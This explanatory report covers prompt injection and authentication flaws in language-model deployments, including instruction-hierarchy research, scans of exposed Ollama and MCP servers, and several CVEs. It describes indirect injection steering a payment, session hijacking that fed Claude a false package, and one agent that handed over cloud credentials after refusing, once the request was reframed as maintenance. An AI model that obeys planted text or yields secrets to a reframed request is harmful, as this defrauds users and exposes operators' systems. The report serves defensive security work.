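# Authentication weaknesses and undetected prompt injection in language model deployments

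## How a deployed language model decides whose instructions to follow

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build these models into customer-service chats, coding tools and office assistants. In these products, the company writes part of the passage, the user types another part, and the rest comes from documents, databases and web pages. Some of these systems also send email, change records or move money, usually with the access rights of the logged-in user.

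Two older ideas, authentication and authorization, govern who may do what in such a system. Authentication means checking that a person, program or message is who or what it claims to be. Authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. A bank's website authenticates customers with a password, then authorizes them to see only their own account.

Prompt injection, a newer problem, occurs when a language model follows text from an outsider as an instruction. The injection is direct when the outsider types the text into the model's input, and indirect when the text is in content the model reads while working, such as an email. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* dates the name to September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison defined the flaw, and the first published description of the indirect form to February 2023.

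### One request, from login to payment

Staff at a fictional wholesaler use an assistant for purchasing. An employee, Mira, asks it to compare a supplier's latest invoice with the order and schedule the payment if the two match.

Mira's browser sends the request to the company's application, which passes it to a server that runs the model. That server should check who is allowed to connect to it. The application asks Mira to log in, but the developers may have let the model server accept connections without authentication because they assumed only their application would contact it. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of common types of software and hardware flaws. Its entry for missing authentication, *CWE-306*, describes how developers protect the main channel but open a second one that they assume is private. Anyone who finds an exposed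 function gains that function's privileges.

After Mira logs in, the server issues an identifier that is sent with each message in place of a password. The server treats every request carrying that identifier as part of Mira's session, a series of exchanges presumed to come from one party. Because the server relies on the identifier to establish whose session it is, anyone who guesses or copies it can send requests as Mira.

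A valid session proves that a request came from Mira's browser, but not that she meant to send it. Depending on how the application stores its login marker, her browser may attach the marker automatically to requests to the application, including one triggered by another website while she was reading it. The application therefore has to check separately that the request began on one of its own pages.

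Next the application assembles the text for the model. On every request, it places the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the user's text. The wholesaler's system prompt describes the assistant's job and limits payments to bank accounts already on file. The application also searches the company's documents and adds the purchase order. The system prompt and the purchase order are both stored, so somebody has to control who can edit them. An outsider who can rewrite the system prompt doesn't need to trick the model. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, tells developers in its 2026 guidance not to use system prompts and other hidden context as the only control over authorization. It also lists the poisoning of retrieved documents as a separate risk.

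The system prompt, Mira's question and the purchase order now reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that it processes. Checking who wrote each part is the hardest of the five checks, because a token contains nothing that verifies its author.

The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it generates a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. A language model that calls tools to carry out a task is called an agent, and it reads the returned text, or tool output, before its next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one open standard for linking language models to tools and data sources. The tools also need permission to act in Mira's accounts. They can get it through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on their account in another without sharing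 a password. Mira approves once, and the program holds a token (unrelated to the tokens of text above) that represents her approval. Anyone who steals the token can use it too. Cory Michal, chief security officer at the software company AppOmni, describes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* how attackers used stolen tokens to read customer records "without ever touching a user's password".

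In Mira's case, the mail tool returns the supplier's message, and the agent reads it and calls the payment tool. The payment tool confirms that Mira's permission is valid and schedules the transfer. Every check succeeds, but the checks only cover Mira and not the supplier, whose message was the last thing the model read before calling the payment tool.

### Why the model cannot check authorship itself

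Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written application runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send commands and values to the database engine separately so that it never runs a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this defense does not work for LLMs because they do not separate instructions from data. An LLM computes a likely next token from all the text so far, whoever supplied it. David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

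The entry *CWE-1427* in MITRE's catalog, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish user input from the developer's directives. MITRE files it under command injection and explains that LLMs by design treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often cannot tell which ones are malicious.

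The entry fits direct injection better than indirect. MITRE advises analysts that when a prompt is built from third-party sources the product should not have trusted, the root cause may be a different weakness. The supplier's email is hard to classify because the assistant had to read it to do its job. An analyst could blame either the way the application built the prompt or the trust it placed in the sender. The label is also unreliable for counting attacks. The *CWE-1427* page kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, links 32 published vulnerabilities to the entry, but one of them concerns a library call in an IBM operating system and has no visible connection to language models.

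Developers give chat models hints about authorship by tagging each passage with a role, such as system, user or tool, and they train the models to rank those roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses the order system, developer, user, tool, and treats everything from tools as untrusted. Its rule for handling conflicts starts with the set of all possible responses and goes down the ranking. At each step, B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. If B ∩ C contains any responses, it becomes the new B. If it is empty, the model should ignore that role's conflicting instructions, and B stays the same.

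If the supplier's email asks the wholesaler's model for payment to a new bank account, the model should follow the system prompt, which forbids this, because no response can satisfy both. But if the email asks for copies of other suppliers' contracts, and no higher-level instruction mentions contracts, a response can satisfy both the email and the instructions above it. Taken literally, the rule lets that request through. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which puts retrieved content and tool output on the lowest of five levels, with no authority to instruct.

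Training teaches the model to follow whichever line its developers choose, and researchers have measured how reliably it does so. Guo and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini, on conflicts between instructions that an attacking model kept making harder. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted to the model's defenses, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves a failure in roughly one case out of eight.

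Deciding whose instructions to follow is harder for agents, since a single role can contain many sources with different levels of authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, wrote 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. The prompts stated each instruction's level openly and contained no disguised attacks. Leading models of April 2026 passed about 40% of the tasks. This figure understates how well they handle individual instructions, because a model must satisfy every instruction that takes precedence to pass a task. Coding tasks have six of these on average, so a model that got each one right 86% of the time would also pass about 40%. Perhaps more telling, changing only how the prompt wrote the privilege levels lowered some frontier models' scores by over eight percentage points.

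*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier benchmarks, one of which found that stating the intended ranking in the prompt helps little. Another found that models respond more to social cues of authority than to the intended ranking.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model judges who is speaking largely by the style of the text, which an outsider can fully control. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to show which role a model assigns to each piece of text. They wrapped identical passages in the tags of five different roles so that the classifiers would learn only the tags. When they removed every tag from a short conversation about gardening, the passages of the model's own reasoning still scored 83% as reasoning, compared with 85% with the tags in place, so the writing style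 was enough to indicate the role. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when measured role confusion was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had a license to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's license, and the billing records were lost.

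Nobody had broken in, and each program had done what its rules permitted. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own license and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone else gets it to use its legitimate rights on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, so the compiler would not need its own license to write there.

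MITRE's *CWE-441* describes the general case, in which a product passes on a request without preserving where it came from, so the product itself appears to be the source. This becomes a vulnerability under three conditions, all of which the purchasing assistant meets. First, the deputy has access that the outsider lacks (the assistant can schedule payments). Second, the outsider cannot make the request directly (the supplier has no login). Third, the outsider can get the deputy to forward something unintentionally, in this case by writing an email.

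The remedy in MITRE's entry is to pass the original requester's identity all the way to the target. This is difficult with an agent. The payment request came from the system prompt, Mira's question, a purchase order and an email together, and there is no record of which one determined the outcome. For this reason, David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but in this view they can only make an LLM's confusion less likely and less damaging. An agent with more tools can do more damage. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports security researcher Ariel Fogel's observation that a successful injection once produced a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions.

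### Unchecked doors, planted text and what goes unnoticed

An outsider who wants the wholesaler's assistant to pay the wrong account can exploit a point where access isn't properly checked, such as by connecting to a server that requires no credentials, taking over Mira's session, sending a request through her browser or rewriting the stored system prompt. The outsider can also plant text where the model will read it. Both routes may lead to the same payment, but they need different defenses. Ordinary engineering provides good access controls against the first. A stronger login for Mira does nothing against text planted in the supplier's email, because she is the legitimate user and the email may really come from the supplier. An attacker can also combine the routes by getting into an unguarded document store and leaving text there for the model to find.

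An injection is undetected if the user doesn't recognize it, the operator's alerts don't flag it, and a later review of the logs doesn't identify it. Each of these checks can fail independently of the others. Mira sees a normal-looking answer. The alerts don't fire because a valid account is calling a permitted tool. An investigator who opens the logs a month later may find the payment request but no copy of the email that prompted it. Any claim that an attack "went undetected" therefore needs to specify which checks missed it.

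The definition also affects how to read the public record. OWASP (2026) says its current list of LLM risks is based on thousands of real-world security incidents. Prompt injection tops that list, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The low count could mean that such attacks are rare or that victims seldom recognize them.

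### Standard names for the missing checks

Most of the checks on Mira's request are not specific to language models. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. These weaknesses remain common. Cross-site request forgery ranked third and missing authorization fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek. Of the five classes below, only prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models.

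| Missing check | Standard weakness class | Effect on the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may reach the server | Missing authentication (CWE-306) | Anyone who can connect can use the model or its tools |
| Whose session this is | Guessable identifiers (CWE-340) | An outsider who guesses Mira's identifier takes over the session |
| Whether the user meant the request | Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | Another website makes Mira's browser send a request |
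| Who may edit stored instructions | Unprotected writable data, a case of missing authorization (CWE-862) | An outsider rewrites the system prompt for every employee |
| Who wrote the text the model is reading | Prompt injection (CWE-1427) | A supplier's email steers a payment |

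## Model servers and tool servers that ask for no credentials

Researchers can measure missing authentication, the first weakness in the table above, from outside, because a server that accepts anyone will also respond to a scanner. Recent scans have concentrated on model servers, which run a language model and answer prompts, and tool servers, which give agents access to databases, mailboxes and other systems, often over MCP.

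### Software built for one computer

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. It downloads a published model and runs in the background so that other programs on the computer, such as a code editor, can send it prompts. According to Ollama's documentation, this local interface does not require authentication, and according to its *FAQ*, it accepts connections only from the same computer by default. Omitting a login is reasonable in that case, since anyone using the computer has usually logged in to it already.

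One setting makes Ollama accept connections from other machines. Someone might change it to share a powerful computer with colleagues or to reach a rented server from a laptop. Ollama still doesn't require a password after the change, so anyone can connect if the machine has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the traffic. An owner can also expose Ollama without changing that setting, by installing a proxy or tunnel that forwards outside traffic to it. Ollama's FAQ gives examples of proxy and tunnel setups, and none of them adds a login.

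In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the security newsletter insecurestack (2026) puts part of the blame on hosting companies, which promote rented servers for running models but mostly leave security guidance out of their tutorials and one-click templates.

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data-security company Cyera, states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces when launched. Ollama's FAQ and NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, contradict this. If the FAQ and the database are right, an ordinary installation becomes public only after somebody changes the default, probably without realizing that the missing login now matters.

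Suppose the wholesaler from the previous section runs its purchasing assistant's model on an exposed Ollama server. A stranger who connects to that server bypasses the company's application, which normally adds the system prompt limiting payments to accounts on file. The stranger writes the whole prompt and chooses which installed model to run, while the wholesaler pays for the hardware and electricity. The stranger still can't access Mira's mailbox as long as only the application holds her permissions.

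The interface also accepts changes. In a test on a private server, insecurestack deleted a model without giving any credentials. An outsider could also fill the disk with downloaded models or create a model with a new system prompt. A later section covers stored instructions that outsiders can rewrite. Opinions differ on whether this open access is a flaw. Ollama documents it as part of the product, but insecurestack reports that Tenable, which makes a vulnerability scanner, gives unauthenticated access to Ollama a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

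Exposed model servers are more dangerous when they are connected to tools. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and the scanning company Censys, found that 48% of exposed Ollama hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS rates tool access without adequate authentication as the most severe risk in its data. With such access, an outsider could get at internal documents by asking the model to summarize them.

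The 48% figure comes from the list of abilities that each server publishes about its models. SentinelLABS treats the tool-use label in that list as a sign that a system is connected to outside programs. But separate software has to run the tools, so the label is better evidence that the model could use tools than that the owner has connected any.

### How many Ollama servers are exposed

Published counts of exposed servers range from about 1,100 to about 300,000. The two earliest, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* and Censys' *Ollama Drama*, are both from September 2025. Cisco's Talos research group and insecurestack used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, while Censys used its own scans.

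| Source | Date | Ollama servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Servers listed by Shodan, found mainly through default network ports |
| Censys | September 2025 | about 10,600 | One day's scan of all ports, with likely decoys removed |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days, across 130 countries |
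| insecurestack | April 2026 | over 25,000 | Servers listed by Shodan |
| Cyera | May 2026 | about 300,000 | No counting method given |

The figure of 175,108 is a cumulative count of hosts. SentinelLABS saw about 63,000 of them (36%) exactly once, and these may have been online only briefly. Another 23,000 or so (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. This smaller group is a better guide to how many servers stay open. Home internet connections also change address from time to time, so one computer could be counted as several hosts if the researchers identified hosts by address.

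Some of the counts are too high because they include honeypots, which are fake servers that security companies run to attract and study attackers. Censys first found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, over half of them in a single Amazon network. More than 70% of the hosts in that network were running 49 or more services, which real servers rarely do. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host had more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots and halved its count by dropping every host with more than 45 services. SentinelLABS and insecurestack do not describe such a filter.

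The two Shodan counts look like the best pair for measuring growth, and insecurestack reports them as a 22-fold rise in seven months. It acknowledges that Shodan has become better at recognizing Ollama, but doubts that this explains the whole increase. The searches also differed somewhat, since Cisco looked mainly at default ports and insecurestack used Shodan's own product label. Censys had found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on non-default ports.

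A stronger reason for doubt is that in September 2025 Censys counted nine times as many servers as Cisco did, even after removing decoys. Two counts can therefore differ that much without any growth. The April figure of 25,000 is less than a fifth higher than Censys's unfiltered count of 21,100. The number of exposed servers probably grew, but nobody has measured by how much.

Cyera's figure of 300,000 publicly accessible Ollama instances is the most recent and the hardest to use, because Cyera doesn't explain whether it comes from one day or many, or whether it includes decoys. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, repeated the number two days later but changed Cyera's "approximately" to "more than". The notice credits Cyera, so it adds no independent support. Counts with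 a stated method suggest that somewhere between 10,000 and 25,000 servers stay open.

Only a small share of these servers answer questions. Cisco sent a harmless test question to the 1,139 servers it found, and models on 214 of them (18.8%) answered. The rest had no model running, although Cisco warns that an outsider could upload one. Censys asked 10,600 servers about their models' purpose and prompts, and about 1,500 (14%) replied. The most common answers were mostly stock introductions, but others revealed what the owner had built, including what seemed to be a chatbot for scripture.

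insecurestack tested whether servers had a model loaded in memory, and 8–12% of the 254 it sampled in the European Union did. Ollama normally unloads a model after five idle minutes, so this percentage is closer to the share of servers in use at that moment. It can't show whether the owner was the one using them.

Changing the port doesn't hide a server for long. Cisco recommends moving Ollama off its default port and removing the identifying text from its replies, among other measures. Censys, which scans every port, still found the relocated servers, some on port numbers so unusual that it suspected an attempt to hide them. Insecurestack advises returning Ollama to local-only access, or putting a private network or a proxy with a login in front of it.

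### Why MCP servers can run without a login

The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and the first version had no authentication mechanism. Developers generally meant MCP servers to run on the user's own machine or inside a trusted network, where a login can seem unnecessary. A revision in March 2025 added a procedure based on OAuth.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), a chapter of the November 2025 specification, labels authorization "OPTIONAL". Web servers that support it "SHOULD" follow the OAuth procedure. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. Programs that communicate within one computer should instead take their credentials from their local environment.

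The fifth version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as "hardening authorization". The draft that followed sets strict rules for servers that opt in to authorization, such as requiring them to refuse a token issued for a different server. But the protocol's documentation shows that authorization is still optional in that draft, so a server with no login still complies with it.

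The cloud-security company Wiz thinks old software is part of the problem. In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, it reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found used the original 2024 version of the protocol. In April 2026, however, Censys found 89.4% of services on the March 2025 version and 8.3% on the original. The findings may differ because client and server agree on a version when they connect, so the result may depend on which version the scanner proposed. If Censys is right, most exposed servers used a version that offered a login, but their developers left it out.

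### What the exposed MCP servers offered

Censys began scanning for MCP on 24 April 2026. By 28 April it had found 12,520 reachable services at 8,758 internet addresses in 56 countries, according to its *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026). One address had 177 services. By 6 May the count had passed 21,000, though much of that increase may come from the new scanner finding servers that were already online.

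An MCP server describes its tools to any program that connects, unless it first demands credentials. Censys read these descriptions and sorted the services by the names of their tools. A service could fall into more than one group, and many fitted none. The seven largest groups that Censys broke down were these:

| Kind of tool | Services | Largest or most sensitive part |
|---|---|---|
| Data and knowledge | 1,776 | 1,056 offered direct database queries |
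| Infrastructure | 1,549 | 687 offered control of a computer, such as running commands |
| Content and media | 523 | 388 collected or searched news |
| Business operations | 504 | 166 connected to company systems for support, sales or chat |
| Finance | 485 | 411 handled market data or trading, and 9 handled payments |
| Commerce | 448 | 356 managed online shops |
| Communication | 246 | 145 handled email, text messages or notifications |

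Around 90 services had tools whose names clearly indicated that they could run any command on the machine. Censys never called the tools, so it doesn't know how many would have worked. Some of the servers may have been unfinished projects, and others may have required a password when a tool was called. Censys judged that one server, which appeared to hold a company's production database settings and many access keys, was most likely a honeypot or a fabricated test.

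Wiz did call some tools, so its findings are more informative about actual harm. It found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all the environments, exposed at least one server to the internet. About 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% led to a sensitive internal system. Wiz doesn't say how many servers these percentages are based on.

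The drop from 42% to 10% matters because much real data is harmless. Wiz notes that many MCP servers allow anonymous access by design, and a public weather service has little reason to require a login. But Wiz also found unauthenticated servers at several large organizations, including Fortune 500 companies. Among the sensitive cases in its study, one server returned a named person's retirement balance without a login, and another opened an internal issue tracker containing security cases and passwords. Tools for changing or deleting records were the second most common problem, but Wiz didn't test them, to avoid causing damage, so it can't confirm that they worked.

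Many of these servers are confused deputies in Hardy's sense. The developer stores a database password or access key in the MCP server, which uses it on behalf of anyone who calls. The database accepts these requests because the credential is valid.

In a few cases the tool was an agent with access to the server's command line, so the model's judgment was the only barrier. One agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials, then supplied them when Wiz's researchers presented the same task as routine maintenance. Wiz recommends requiring a login before any tool runs, even if the list of tools stays public, and giving the server's stored credentials as few rights as possible.

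The Censys total doesn't show what share of MCP servers lack a login, because a server that requires credentials first would not have listed its tools for the scanner. An academic study of 7,973 remote MCP servers, discussed in the next section, found that 40.55% lacked a login.

### A memory bug that anyone could reach

In May 2026, a flaw in Ollama showed how a missing login can make an ordinary programming error worse. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, calls it Bleeding Llama. It is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of software flaws.

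Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert it to a different numerical precision. Versions before 0.17.1 did not check the data size listed in the file against the data actually present. If the listed size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into neighboring memory and saved what it read as part of the new model. An outsider could then have Ollama send that model to another server.

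The neighboring memory belonged to the same running program and, according to NIST's entry, could contain access keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. Cyera adds that companies often connect coding agents to Ollama, in which case file contents and tool output would pass through the same memory.

The flaw is an out-of-bounds read, a kind of bug programmers have long known, and NIST's entry lists no other weakness. It was so serious because neither the function that converted the file nor the one that sent it away required a login. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs no privileges. If a login had been required, the risk would have been mainly from colleagues. The fix makes Ollama check the stated size against the real one before converting a file. It doesn't add a login, so an updated server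 on the public internet still accepts prompts from anyone.

Many operators had no reason to update quickly. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama released a fix on 24 February. *Three Ollama CVEs* (2026), by Mondoo, another security company, points out that the release notes described new features and included no security note. According to Cyera's timeline, the researcher warned Ollama two days after the release that users would not know the update was urgent unless the company flagged it as a security fix.

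A CVE number would have helped, because companies use these numbers to find software that needs updating. At Ollama's request, the researcher applied to MITRE for one on 2 March. The application was still unresolved eight weeks later, so the researcher applied to Echo, another organization that can assign CVE numbers, and received one within two days. Cyera says the record was published on 1 May, while MITRE and NIST give 4 May. Either way, more than nine weeks had passed since the fix. During that time, anyone who compared the code before and after the fix could have worked out what had changed.

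Ollama's update process made the delay worse for servers. On Mac and Windows, Ollama downloads new versions automatically and waits for the user to restart it. On Linux, the usual system for rented servers, the owner has to run the installer again. Someone who set up a server from a tutorial and forgot about it would not have restarted or reinstalled it. The record listed no known exploitation when it appeared, but that entry describes only that day, before the flaw was widely known.

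### What is known about abuse

The scans show that a stranger could connect to these servers and, in a minority of cases, get an answer or some data, but they don't show that an attacker did.

Criminals have used some exposed servers. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* cites a Pillar Security report on Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that targeted exposed model servers. The campaign was a case of "LLMjacking", in which attackers use a model at its owner's expense. SC Media gives no number of victims, so its article doesn't show how common such abuse is.

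SentinelLABS describes other ways attackers could use these servers, such as writing spam and phishing messages for free or routing traffic through a household's trusted internet address, but its scan did not observe any of these uses. The scan did find at least 201 hosts whose system prompts used a standard template for removing a model's safety limits. SentinelLABS interprets this as a sign of the operators' intent, but intruders may have added some of the templates, since outsiders can create models with their own system prompts on an open Ollama server.

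The shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that abuse is rare. Wiz explains that a malicious call to an exposed MCP server looks almost the same as a legitimate one, and there is no failed login to trigger an alert. When the tool is an agent, prompt logs might reveal a suspicious request, but many operators don't keep them.

Researchers who find an exposed server often can't warn its owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16–19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's server, but nobody can do the same to a computer in someone's home. insecurestack observes that a student's side project looks the same from outside as a server processing customer data for a regulated company.

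## Guessable sessions, shared secrets and faulty delegated login

A server that asks for credentials can still mistake one party for another. This usually happens because it accepts unreliable proof of identity, such as a session number that an outsider can predict, an email address that anyone can look up, or a login approval that ends up with the wrong program.

### Session identifiers taken from memory addresses

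Oat++ is a free C++ framework for building web applications. Its add-on oatpp-mcp lets developers offer an application's functions to language models over MCP. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a flaw that the software-security company found in the add-on and disclosed in October 2025.

An MCP client is the program that connects a model to a server. In the connection method discussed here, the client keeps one connection open to receive replies and sends requests separately. Each request includes a session identifier, which the server uses to choose which open connection gets the reply.

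Oatpp-mcp relied on the session identifier alone and didn't check that a request came from the client that opened the session. The identifier was the memory address of the session's data, not a random value. Programs reuse memory after freeing it, so a closed session's identifier can later belong to a different client. An outsider with network access to the server could therefore predict someone else's identifier and send requests under it.

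The server then delivers the replies to the victim. JFrog demonstrated this with Anthropic's model Claude, connected to a test server that recommended packages of ready-made Python code. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude dropped the genuine reply and presented a package that the researchers had chosen. If the wholesaler's purchasing assistant looked up a supplier's bank details through such a server, an outsider could make it receive a different supplier's details.

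Neither Claude nor the user had an obvious way to notice the false reply, because it came from the right server, in the expected format, over a connection that the client itself had opened. Most clients accept only replies whose number matches a request they have sent, but they often number requests consecutively, so the next number is easy to predict. JFrog calls the technique "prompt hijacking". The reply can contain a prompt injection, but a wrong package name alone can also do harm.

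JFrog's formal advisory, *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025), rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025), a database copy of the public record, lists the ratings behind that score. JFrog rated the attack as complex, presumably because the outsider must hold the right identifier at the right moment, and as dependent on some action by the victim. It rated the loss of confidentiality as zero, since the replies go to the victim and not the outsider, but the harm to the data's accuracy and the service's availability as high.

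The standard formula would give 9.1 to an attack that did the same harm but was simple and needed nothing from the victim. The medium score therefore mostly reflects how difficult the attack is. It also covers only harm to the vulnerable software itself, not what happens if an agent installs the wrong package or pays the wrong account.

The add-on probably has few users. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows that 46 users had bookmarked it by October 2025. Its developers last changed the code in December 2024, four days after creating the project. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry 20 minutes after the record appeared. A statistical forecast that GCVE reproduces put the chance of exploitation at 0.4% in September 2026.

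JFrog's advisory offers no mitigation, and the CVE record lists no fixed version. JFrog recommends that servers use a secure random generator to create identifiers with at least 128 bits of randomness, and that they let sessions expire. It also advises clients to use unpredictable request numbers.

JFrog writes that MCP requires session identifiers to be unique and cryptographically secure, but the March 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) only says that they "SHOULD" be. That specification came out three months after the last recorded change to oatpp-mcp. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) later made random identifiers compulsory and added that servers "MUST NOT use sessions for authentication". Servers that use authorization must instead verify every request, and they should tie each session to the user named in a verified token. Randomness only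 prevents guessing, while tying the session to a user also helps when an identifier leaks, because whoever finds it would still need that user's token.

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now carries the information that the server needs to process it. A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as a shopping cart, can issue a "handle" that the model passes back as an ordinary tool input.

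Handles bring back part of the old risk. The current edition of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an outsider who guesses or obtains a handle can reach another user's data if the server doesn't check who owns it. The model can also see the handle and pass it from one tool to another, which the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) presents as an advantage. This puts the handle in the text that the model processes, where transcripts may preserve it or an injected instruction may expose it.

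### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal requests. Employees can reach its chatbot, Virtual Agent, through external chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. A separate application, Now Assist AI Agents, adds agents that can carry out tasks on the platform.

When ServiceNow's platform receives a message from outside, it must check which program is connecting and which employee that program is acting for. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, found that both checks were faulty in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni calls it BodySnatcher.

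The connecting program identified itself with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow had shipped the same one to all its customers. Anyone who learned it could use it at any company where these connections were active. The platform then matched the sender to an employee's account by email address alone, without requiring a password or a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app. This bypassed the company's normal login, however strict, and the platform treated every later message in the conversation as coming from that employee.

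AppOmni considered the risk from these two errors alone "relatively minimal". An impersonator could write to human support staff as a trusted colleague, but the replies went to an address the impersonator didn't control. AI agents made the flaw critical because they could act on a message without the impersonator seeing a reply. Costello found that an impersonator could run any active agent this way, even one the customer had never made available in a chat, if the impersonated user had the necessary permissions. ServiceNow also supplied a sample agent that could create records in any table of the customer's database. In a demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and used this agent to create a new account with full administrator rights.

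The agent asked for confirmation in the conversation before making each change, but the platform had already identified the impersonator as the administrator, so it accepted the impersonator's approval. Human approval adds little protection when the same faulty check identifies both the requester and the approver.

Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers the same day. It replaced the shared secret and removed the sample agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to update to at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and at least version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

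MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3. ServiceNow used a newer version of the scoring system than JFrog did, so 9.3 and 6.8 aren't directly comparable. ServiceNow also filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", so someone searching for authentication weaknesses by category could easily miss it.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. As of 14 January 2026, CISA had recorded no exploitation, and the trade publication TechInformed titled its article *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*. Hosted customers had the fix more than ten weeks before the public record appeared, so attackers had little chance to use the disclosure against them. Exploitation before 30 October is harder to rule out, because an impersonator's actions would have run under a real employee's identity and an investigator would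 need some other reason to suspect them.

AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, warns that the fix wouldn't cover similar connections that customers may have built themselves. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever the platform links an outside person to an account. This requires changing the setting and also making sure that the script that links accounts carries out the check. AppOmni also advises companies to review new agents before use and to switch off agents that nobody needs, since an agent could be exploitable merely by being active.

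### How delegated login works

In delegated login, the wrong program can get access even when the login page is genuine and the user logs in correctly. This is possible because OAuth involves several parties that have to identify one another.

Suppose Mira wants the purchasing assistant to read her files in an online document store that has an MCP server. The assistant sends her browser to an authorization server, which runs the login page. Mira logs in and agrees, on a consent page, to give the assistant access. The authorization server then sends her browser to the assistant's return address with a one-time code. The assistant exchanges the code for a token, which it attaches to later requests.

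Whoever receives the code may be able to exchange it, so the authorization server should send it only to a return address that belongs to the program Mira thinks she is approving. A second safeguard, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), prevents someone who intercepts only the code from exchanging it. For each login, the program generates a secret, sends a scrambled version at the start, and sends the original when it exchanges the code. PKCE doesn't help if the outsider's own program began the login, because the outsider then knows the secret.

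To check a return address, the authorization server needs information about the program beforehand. Traditionally, a developer registers a program by hand with each service and lists its return addresses. This is impractical for MCP, which lets many code editors, desktop applications and agents connect to thousands of servers.

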